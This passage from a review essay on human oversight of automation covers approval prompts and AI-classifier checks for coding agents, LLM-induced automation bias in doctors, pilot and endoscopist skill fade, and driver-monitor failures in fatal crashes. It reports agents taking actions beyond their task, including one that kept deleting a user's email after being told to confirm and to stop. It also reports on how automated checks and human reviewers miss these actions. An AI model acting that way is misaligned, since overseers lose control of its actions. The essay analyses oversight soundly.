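*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a lower but still substantial miss rate among people without software backgrounds. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven. They spent about eight seconds on each action and finished in under two and a half minutes, so prolonged habituation can't explain the approvals. Some approvals may have been deliberate, since 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the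 airport to confirm a flight, which is fairly harmless. Excluding that call, participants approved 32% of the actions that went beyond the task.

Some approval prompts contain too little information for even a careful reader to spot a harmful action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, and a developer can learn almost nothing by studying it because any harmful instructions are inside the script.

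### What the developers of agents changed

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Plan Mode, in which the user reviews and approves a whole plan before the agent starts. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a setting that replaces most approval prompts with a second AI model, which checks risky actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or unauthorised. This setting became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a similar change at Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool. Both companies made the change because people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. About 7% of chats in Cursor's new mode interrupt the user at least once.

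Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so the check and the human together would have stopped 943. If their misses were independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that get past the software therefore seem to be harder for people to catch too, which weakens any safety argument that multiplies the two miss probabilities.

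The check also does less well on real cases. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic called the check "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

Yan's experiment provides no evidence that people read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. In a second group, a model handled eight routine actions, leaving participants with ten prompts instead of 18, and they approved 46% of the actions that went beyond the task. A third group set its own rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts, but approved 67% of the overreaching actions it was asked about. The experiment was short, and the groups differed in more than the number of prompts. Over months, fewer prompts could also recreate the problem Bainbridge described, in which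 operators are left with only the hard cases.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias also affects people who only take advice from a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These physicians scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), and their first-choice diagnosis was correct 18.3 points less often. These averages cover all six cases, so the drop on the three with errors was presumably about twice as large.

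The other physicians, however, received error-free advice, so the trial can't separate the harm of being misled from the loss of good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) had a better comparison, because its assistant also generated suggestions when the physician couldn't see them. Thirteen family doctors carried out 260 simulated consultations. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion agreed with it in 55.8% of cases, while doctors who didn't see it reached the same wrong answer in 38.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three more often with the assistant (74.6%) than without it (62.3%).

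The format of an AI's answer also seems to affect how often people follow its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), radiologists saw GPT-4's real answers, including its mistakes. They followed a wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases when they saw a plain answer, about 30% with step-by-step reasoning, and 63% to 80% with a ranked list of five possibilities. GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format, so differences between the cases may explain some of the gap.

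Evidence from real clinics is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and the notes of those who didn't. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but the study didn't test whether physicians would catch planted errors.

None of these studies tracked the same doctors over months of use, so they show how much doctors rely on advice but not whether that reliance grows. The closest to such a study is an older mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The first ten suggestions from a supposed AI were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 46% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right.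 The review found no direct test of whether the fluent language of newer models makes the bias worse.

### Article 14 and awareness

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias. High-risk uses include hiring and some medical devices, so the article usually doesn't apply to an ordinary coding agent.

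These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the usual models of oversight assume a person receives a classifier's output, which poorly describes an agent that takes hundreds of actions.

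There is little evidence that awareness alone helps. Wrong advice hurt the performance of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. There was no untrained group, so we can't tell how much worse they would have done without the training. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an incorrect AI classification of patients influenced most physicians regardless of how reliable they thought the system was. Among the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 70% of those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest, though awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness.

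*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a more hopeful result. In this trial, 72 trained physicians saw six recommendations, three of them wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both aids together, but the traffic light, unlike a warning about bias, showed physicians which recommendations to check more closely.

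Effort is part of the reason people let an AI's mistakes through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Suppose one approval prompt in 10,000 is for a dangerous command and each prompt takes ten seconds to read. A developer would then spend about 28 hours reading for every dangerous command, and knowing about automation bias wouldn't reduce that time.

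### What carries over from cars and cockpits

Two findings about drivers apply best to people who supervise AI agents. People check less over an uneventful stretch, and they adapt to the safeguard itself. Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel before the reminders escalated. Similarly, Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The numbers from driving don't transfer, though. Takeover time doesn't apply to a prompt that waits indefinitely, and a miss probability measured on a test track can't be used for a code editor.

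With automatic approval, the supervisor has a time budget again. The agent no longer waits, so the supervisor has to notice a problem and interrupt before the damage is done, much like the driver of a Level 2 car. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. People can often undo what an agent has done, which is an advantage over cars. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. A developer with a backup can restore a deleted file days later, but has to stop an email before the agent sends it.

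## Does manual skill fade, and can practice preserve it?

A pilot who takes over from an autopilot immediately needs both manual and cognitive skills. The manual skill is hand-flying, which means reading the instruments and adjusting the controls in response. The cognitive skills include keeping track of the aircraft's position, remembering the next step, working out which instrument is wrong and deciding what to do about it. Bainbridge argued that operators lose both kinds of skill when they don't use them. Later research suggests that cognitive skills fade faster, but researchers disagree about how much hand-flying declines.

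*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient at flying on instruments, stopped them flying for four months, and then tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and at other cognitive tasks.

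Feedback probably explains part of the difference. When an aircraft drifts off course, an instrument shows the error and the pilot can correct it within seconds, even when out of practice. A pilot who forgets a step in a procedure gets no such signal, and the omission can make all the later steps fail.

### Sixteen 747 pilots

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a full flight simulator. To test hand-flying, they switched off the autopilot and then the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to move the controls. They counted an error when the aircraft strayed more than 300 feet from its assigned altitude or 10 knots from its assigned speed, or when the course needle reached the end of its scale.

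The pilots mostly coped, although only two practised without the two aids at least sometimes. During the arrival, they missed 15% of speed assignments and 10% of altitude assignments without the aids, compared with 8% and 2% when the automation did everything. These differences were not statistically significant. They had more trouble climbing away from an abandoned landing, missing 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

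For the cognitive tests, the pilots navigated by radio beacons instead of using the computer that normally follows the route. They also faced three instrument failures, and Casner and colleagues had secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified each failure.

| Error | Pilots who made it |
|---|---|
| Didn't set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
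| Descended below the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |
| Followed a faulty altimeter to the wrong altitude | 12 of 16 |
| Followed a faulty heading indicator off course | 6 of 16 |
| Followed false airspeed readings until the stall warning went off | 15 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without an error. Nearly all the pilots could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they still knew how to use the equipment. The serious errors came when they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot has to "build that picture, rely on it, and update it".

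The false airspeed readings resemble the fault on Air France 447. At the first stall warning, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

The experiment shows what these pilots could no longer do reliably, but not how much of that loss automation caused, because it had no comparison group of pilots who regularly navigated by beacon. None of the 16 pilots practised beacon navigation, but 11 flew with the autopilot off at least sometimes, which could explain why the group had kept its hand-flying skill better. The 1971 experiment is useful here because its pilots stopped practising both kinds of skill for the same length of time.

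Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their cognitive skills by closely following what the automation does. This would be an easy remedy, but the correlations may only mean that distracted people make more mistakes that day.

### Is hand-flying really intact?

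Ebbatson's *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009; study also reported in a 2010 journal article) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline. They had just passed their annual licence check. Each flew a simulated approach on one engine in a crosswind, without autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle, and then had to climb away because cloud hid the runway. An examiner judged 22% of the pilots tolerable but weak.

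Pilots' total flying hours did not predict any measure of performance, but the number of approaches they had flown by hand in the past month did predict some. Pilots who had flown more of these approaches (the range was none to ten) held their airspeed more steadily. The correlation was 0.44, so recent practice accounts for about 19% of the variation in airspeed control. Poor airspeed control is a common factor in accidents that investigators attribute to poor handling. Recent practice did not significantly predict how closely pilots followed the radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway.

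Ebbatson used about 70 measures, and recent practice was significantly related to 12 of them, all in the expected direction. Chance alone would produce about four significant relationships. However, pilots partly choose how often to fly by hand, so the better ones may practise more.

*Flying the Needles* (2016), by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, reduces that problem by comparing pilots whose routes give them very different amounts of practice. A European airline selected 126 of its pilots at random. In a simulated approach to Munich, they lost the autopilot and flight director eight minutes before touchdown, in gusty wind and low cloud. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar report each group's averages in *Stirring the Pot* (2018).

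| Group | Pilots | Landings in the past 30 days | Total flying hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 16.1 | 3,438 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 16.6 | 11,276 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 2.4 | 7,204 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 3.5 | 14,969 |

Long-haul pilots flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and this route type predicted precision better than any other factor. Recent practice mattered more than total experience or years since flight school.

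In an earlier paper from the same research programme, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains' typical deviation from the ideal path was more than twice as large as the first officers'. Seven captains (26%) strayed outside the licensing limits, compared with two first officers (7%). The difference in failure rates could be due to chance, but the difference in typical deviation is too consistent for that.

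Practice may not explain all of the gap. The long-haul pilots flew the Airbus A340, which is over four times as heavy as the short-haul A320, although Airbus designed the two to handle alike. Long-haul pilots were also more likely to leave small, steady deviations uncorrected, so some of their imprecision may come from how they choose to fly.

These results conflict with those of Casner and colleagues less than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas the seven captains broke a licensing limit of one dot of deflection, well short of the end. Their pilots were also volunteers, who may be more skilled than average, while the European airline chose nearly all of its pilots itself. Most likely, hand-flying becomes less precise within months of little practice but seldom fails completely in pilots who once learned it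 well. Whether this is safe enough depends on the margin for error, since straying 200 feet poses little danger at 10,000 feet but is dangerous close to the runway.

### The colonoscopy study

Colonoscopy offers a rare comparison of the same doctors before and after automation. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the AI or left it off depending on the date of the procedure, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

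In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In unassisted procedures during the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The true share of patients with an adenoma is unknown, but if it was 40% in both periods, the doctors missed 29% of the patients who had one before the AI arrived and 44% afterwards.

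The study was observational, and the patients changed along with the technology. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the decline remained. But detection was lower with the AI switched on (25.3%) than before the centres introduced it, even though such systems raise detection by about eight percentage points in trials. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the new patients had fewer adenomas. The second explanation seems at least as likely.

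"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word for what happened. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average. After the AI arrived, they still did nearly half of their procedures without it, which is far more practice than a long-haul pilot gets. They seem unlikely to have lost much skill in three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less carefully when there were none. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors become less motivated and less focused. If so, unassisted practice alone might not help, because these doctors were already getting plenty.

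van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation", in which doctors do less of what the AI does well and pay more attention to other parts of the job. They recommend regular periods with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say that they designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that clinical trials now need to establish whether the effect is real.

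A longer study found no decline in detection without the AI. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (October 2025), an editorial, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and analysed more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Unassisted detection rose among doctors who were already finding adenomas in at least 25% of patients at the start. The result calls for some caution because the team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also says that the decline in the Polish study was concentrated among less experienced doctors, but all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced. Together, the two studies give good reason to measure unassisted performance after introducing AI, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much that performance changes.

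### Drivers

There is hardly any direct evidence about skill loss in drivers. Some of the Australian drivers interviewed about driver assistance raised it as a concern, but interviews can't measure it. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment with real cars that wasn't about automation but concluded that even experienced motorists don't necessarily keep skills they once mastered.

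Most owners of partly automated cars still steer often enough that their ordinary steering seems unlikely to fade much at present. Someone who drives 10,000 km a year and uses automation for 70% of it still drives 3,000 km by hand, whereas a long-haul pilot may land only two or three times a month. The greater concern is skills that drivers rarely use, such as emergency braking and swerving, and skills that automation takes over most completely, such as anticipating what other drivers will do several seconds ahead.

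New drivers may be more vulnerable. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring results about hand-flying apply only to people who had already mastered it. A person who learns to drive in a car that does most of the steering may never master manual driving, leaving little skill to preserve.

### How much practice is enough?

Aviation authorities' main remedy for fading manual skill is to encourage pilots to fly by hand. In 2013 the FAA and EASA urged airlines to promote manual flying when conditions are suitable. In November 2022 the FAA published broader, non-binding guidance on managing the flight path, which covers manual flying policy and training. Since March 2019, American airlines have also been required to give pilots simulator training in flying by hand in slow flight, during arrivals and departures, and without reliable airspeed readings.

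The rules on recent experience are weaker. An airline pilot generally needs three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, regardless of how much of each flight the autopilot handled. The long-haul first officers at the European airline averaged about seven landings in that time, so a pilot can meet this rule and still fly less precisely than colleagues on shorter routes. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA could not determine how often airline pilots fly by hand.

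Nobody has established how much manual skill a given amount of practice preserves. Ebbatson's pilots averaged three manual approaches a month, and those who flew more tended to do better, but the study didn't identify how many were enough. The European comparison shows a difference between roughly three landings a month and 16, but has no data in between. To set a sensible minimum, an airline would need to randomly assign pilots different amounts of practice and test them several months later.

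The type of practice matters too. Casner and colleagues think that hand-flying with the flight director on probably doesn't keep instrument scanning sharp, because the display already shows pilots what to do. Pilots who said they practised interpreting puzzling instrument readings in training did no better with the three failures than those who didn't, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar ones. Casner and colleagues propose practising cognitive skills more often, possibly on computer-based simulators, which are much cheaper than full flight simulators. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest moving pilots between long-haul and short-haul routes more often.

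### Handing the task back at intervals

Operators can practice between training days. Under adaptive allocation, the system returns a task to the operator, either on a schedule or when the operator's performance drops.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested the effect of a short period of manual control in 1996, using the flight simulation from the complacency experiments over three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine gauges from the computer for ten minutes. In a second group, only those who had been monitoring poorly took over. In the comparison groups, the computer kept the task throughout. All groups caught few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, the first two groups caught significantly more than the comparison groups.

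The manual period took only ten minutes, and its benefit lasted into the next session. But the experiment measured how well people monitored the gauges, so it provides little evidence about retaining skill. It also ended within an hour of the manual period, so it doesn't show whether the effect would survive months of repetition, when people might come to treat the manual periods as a routine interruption.

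Later tests have been encouraging but address different questions. In 2009 Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser had people supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles. Those who got automated help only when they began to overlook changes on a map noticed more changes than those who had the help all the time. In a driving simulator study published in 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues returned control to some drivers at regular intervals and to others when they had looked away from the road for too long. The first group steered more steadily afterwards. Drivers in both groups took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering, so each handover creates a short period of worse driving.

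Designers also use adaptive allocation to reduce risk from moment to moment, which can conflict with preserving skill. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, propose a car that continuously adjusts its automation to the driver's state and the complexity of the road. They score the driver's deficit and the vehicle's deficit from 0 to 1 and define

$$\text{cumulative deficit} = \text{vehicle deficit} + \text{driver deficit} - 1.$$

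If the result is positive, the driver and car together can't handle the driving task, and the car might have to stop. A car with a deficit of 0.4 and a driver with a deficit of 0.3 score −0.3, so they have some capacity to spare. The framework is still theoretical because nobody can reliably measure these quantities. A car that followed it might take over more driving from people who are often tired or distracted. This would be safer in the short term, but over several years the least attentive drivers would get the least practice.

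### The cost of practice

Operators who practise manually do without the automation's help, which can cause the kind of accident the practice is meant to prevent. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 whose crew chose to fly the approach to East Midlands airport by hand in fairly good weather. They hadn't selected the flight director's approach mode, so it didn't prompt them to descend, and the aircraft was slightly too high. They switched the flight director off, but the pilot couldn't stabilise the approach, let the speed drop too far and struck the tail on the runway. Investigators found the pilot's manual flying skill inadequate.

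A short calculation shows when such practice is worthwhile. Suppose situations that need a rescue arise at rate $\lambda$ under automation, and that the operator's miss probability is $p_0$ without practice and $p_1$ with it. Practice takes up a share $s$ of all driving, and manual driving causes harm at rate $m$. Practice reduces total harm if

$$(1-s)\,\lambda p_1 + s\,m < \lambda p_0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad s < \frac{\lambda\,(p_0 - p_1)}{m - \lambda p_1}.$$

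As an example with invented figures, suppose practice halves the chance that an operator misses a needed takeover, from 2% to 1%, and manual driving causes harm three times per million kilometres. If a takeover is needed once every 10,000 km, practice reduces total harm as long as it takes up less than half of all driving. If a takeover is needed only once every million kilometres, the limit falls to about 0.3%, or one kilometre in 300, which may be too little to maintain anyone's skills.

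As automation improves, operators' skills fade faster, yet practising on the road or in the air becomes harder to justify. Airlines can largely avoid this problem by using simulators, but car makers can't.

### What a safety argument would have to record

A licence shows that an operator once had the necessary skill. A safety argument that uses this skill as evidence of a low miss probability would also need records of how long ago the operator last did the task by hand, how often they had done it in recent months, and which aids were on at the time. Control skills and cognitive skills would need separate records, because a pilot can keep one while losing the other. Airlines and car makers could collect much of this data automatically, since aircraft and many cars can log when the automation is engaged.

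It would also need test results from people at the end of the longest gap the rules allow. If pilots may go 90 days with only three landings, the relevant miss probability is that of a pilot who has done exactly that. An average over the whole workforce would understate this pilot's miss probability.

The tests should come without warning, because advance notice could inflate the results, just as familiar training exercises overstate how well pilots handle surprises. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) reports that airline pilots, who hadn't been briefed on the manoeuvres beforehand, flew basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard required for their licence. According to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, Gillen's pilots also rated their own skills higher than their performance justified, so a questionnaire can't replace the test.

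## Can a monitoring system keep the operator ready?

Even an operator whose skills are intact is not ready to take over while looking at a phone. Car makers therefore fit driver monitoring systems, which estimate whether the driver is attentive and issue alerts when not. In a safety argument, a monitoring system is a run-time check on the assumption that the driver is ready to intervene. It has to detect when the driver isn't ready and respond.

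Most monitors use a camera to track the driver's eyes and head, or a sensor to measure torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. Software classifies the driver as attentive or inattentive. If the driver seems inattentive for too long, the car usually shows a message, then adds sounds or vibration, and eventually slows down. Some cars also lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

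No sensor measures readiness directly.

| What the sensor measures | What the software infers | What the safety argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| direction of the eyes and head | the driver is looking at the road | the driver has seen the hazard and understood it |
| torque on the wheel | the driver's hands are on the wheel | the driver can steer or brake in time |

On Volvo's test track, some drivers crashed with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Monitoring software would have correctly classified them as attentive, but the safety argument would still have failed because their attention didn't prevent the crashes. In two fatal crashes in 2024, however, a monitor classified the drivers as attentive when they almost certainly weren't.

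### One second of road in five

Both crashes involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on mapped motorways at up to 80 mph. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the system's driver monitor, which tracks the driver's gaze with a camera on the steering column. If the driver looks away for five seconds without a break, the car shows a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look back, the alerts become more urgent, and the car finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop. A glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarts the five-second count.

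On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving through San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph, following directions on his car's central screen to a charging station. A Honda was stopped in his lane. He had a clear view of it for about 12 seconds, and another driver had just swerved around it. Neither he nor his car braked or steered away, and the crash killed the Honda's driver.

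The monitor had warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. It also recorded where he looked during the last five seconds:

| Screen | Road | Screen | Road | Screen | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 s | 0.4 s | 1.6 s | 0.4 s | 1.0 s | 0.2 s |

He looked at the road for a total of one of those five seconds. The software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning. (One passage of the NTSB report gives his total time looking at the road as at most 0.4 seconds, but that is the length of his longest single glance.)

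The software followed its rule correctly. Under this rule, a driver could in principle look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, even with their eyes off the road 96% of the time. Each of the San Antonio driver's glances at the screen was also shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, recommends for in-car devices, so the danger is visible only when the glances are added up.

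A driver can also look at the road and miss what is there. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. A driver on a quiet motorway at night expects a stopped car even less than those viewers expected a hazard.

The driver told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road". The NTSB concluded that he had relied too much on the automation. It ruled out inexperience, because he had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles. People also look at navigation screens when they drive by hand, so automation may not explain every glance. But he received two warnings in the last half minute, each for looking away for at least five seconds, so over-reliance is the most plausible explanation.

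### A phone in the line of sight

Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, a 23-year-old woman drove another Mach-E into two stopped cars on a motorway in Philadelphia. One had broken down, and the driver of the other had stopped to help. Both of those drivers died. The Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit.

The monitor had warned her once, 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds it recorded her as looking at the windscreen and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But a photograph it took two seconds before impact shows her left hand holding a dark rectangular object, apparently a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

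NTSB investigators tested whether a phone in that position could fool the monitor. In November 2024, they sat a volunteer in a stationary Mach-E at a Ford facility and matched his posture to the photograph. He looked at a series of targets while they read off how the software classified his gaze.

| Where the volunteer looked | Classification |
|---|---|
| top of the steering wheel, no phone | instruments |
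| phone held upright at the top of the wheel | windscreen |
| phone held sideways at the top of the wheel | windscreen |
| markers just below the windscreen | instruments, apart from one case that alternated between the two |

The camera faces the driver from below the top of the wheel, so it can't see an object between the wheel and the windscreen. It measured the direction of the volunteer's gaze fairly well, but it couldn't detect that his eyes were focused on something half a metre away.

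The test used one volunteer, who was three inches taller than the driver. It shows that the driver could have used a phone without triggering an alert, but not that she did. Her phone records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, and investigators never got access to the phone itself. The NTSB considers phone use likely.

### The other causes

Alcohol was a major factor in Philadelphia. The NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, roughly twice the legal limit of 0.08, and cannabis may have impaired her further. The monitor was designed to detect only distraction, so it would not have recognised a drunk driver who faced forward. In San Antonio, the Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the legal limit, which may be why he had stopped.

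The car's speed also reduced the time the driver had to react. At 71 mph, the Philadelphia driver had the stopped cars in view for at most about five seconds, and a car swerving ahead of her may have hidden them for part of that time. At 45 mph, she would have had nearly eight seconds. BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving in the roadworks and didn't require drivers to turn on the function that adjusts the car's speed to the limit. Even with that function on, drivers could set a speed 20 mph above the limit.

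Ford's explanations to the investigators were mostly about the limits of its sensors. At long range, signs and bridges can look like stopped vehicles, and braking for them endangers the traffic behind. Ford therefore designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, a restriction the owner's manual did not mention. The separate emergency braking system was switched on in both cars, but Ford said it wouldn't expect current systems of this kind to respond to a stationary vehicle in conditions like these. The trade-off is reasonable, but it left the driver as the only dependable protection against a stopped car at motorway speed.

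The NTSB asked Ford to make the monitors in its new cars add up short glances, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone, and time their alerts to limit how long drivers look away from the road. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to allow less speeding. It recommended that NHTSA require all new cars with Level 2 systems to have similar monitors, record data and automatically notify the manufacturer of crashes, and that the US Department of Transportation write guidelines for such systems. In letters of 14 April, NTSB (2026) requested replies within 90 days, but it cannot enforce its recommendations.

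The recommendation on notification matters for any safety argument that needs updating after launch. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Ford already collects gaze and alert data, with odometer readings, from a random sample of its cars, and could use them to check whether alerts become more common as owners gain experience. But the data would not include anything the monitor fails to detect, such as a phone held in front of the windscreen.

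### Fourteen new Tesla drivers

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how drivers adapt to a monitoring system. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Tesla's Autopilot then monitored drivers only by measuring steering torque. Its first warning was a silent message on the central screen with a flashing light. If the driver did nothing, the car added sounds, usually after about 15 seconds, and eventually slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

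The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Warnings that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of first-stage warnings | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

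Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the timing of the warnings and used the gaps between them for other activities. The drivers took their hands off the wheel more often and ended the warnings before they escalated. By week 4, they also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a warning ended. First-stage warnings became shorter, and in that sense drivers responded faster, as the paper reports, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took just as long as before to put one back.

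Around first-stage warnings, the share of time drivers spent looking at things other than the road or the car's screen rose by 9 percentage points. Looking at the screen fell by 8 points, so the total time with eyes off the road hardly changed. Activities unrelated to driving also rose by 9 points, which suggests phones and similar distractions partly replaced the screen. The analysis covers only the seconds around each warning, so it doesn't measure how much drivers looked away over whole trips.

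The warnings also had drawbacks. In 52% of the first-stage cases that analysts could code, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel when the warning began, because a resting hand may produce too little torque. While a warning was on, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77% to 56%, mainly because the message was on the central screen. Drivers could also satisfy the system without paying attention. They ended 14% of warnings by turning a scroll wheel on the steering wheel, and 3% by moving the steering wheel with a knee or another body part.

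Mueller and colleagues nevertheless conclude that if drivers can learn a system's limits this quickly, well-designed safeguards can teach them safer habits. The fall in lockouts supports this to some extent, since a lockout stops the driver from using the system, whereas a silent message barely inconveniences them. But one driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, and three drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after being locked out, two of them after only two seconds. The study also had no comparison group with weaker safeguards, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate getting used to Autopilot from getting used to the car.

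Researchers have suggested earlier warnings, faster escalation and a monitor that becomes stricter with drivers who keep looking away, though they say that this needs testing. Another option is to give drivers more of the work. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs and colleagues which found that drivers stay more engaged when the car centres itself less precisely and lets them share the steering. This approach doesn't rely on an inattention detector that drivers could fool, but it works only in systems that require hands on the wheel.

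### Missed detections and false alarms

A monitor can miss an inattentive driver or warn an attentive one. Making it more sensitive reduces misses but produces more false alarms, mostly for careful drivers.

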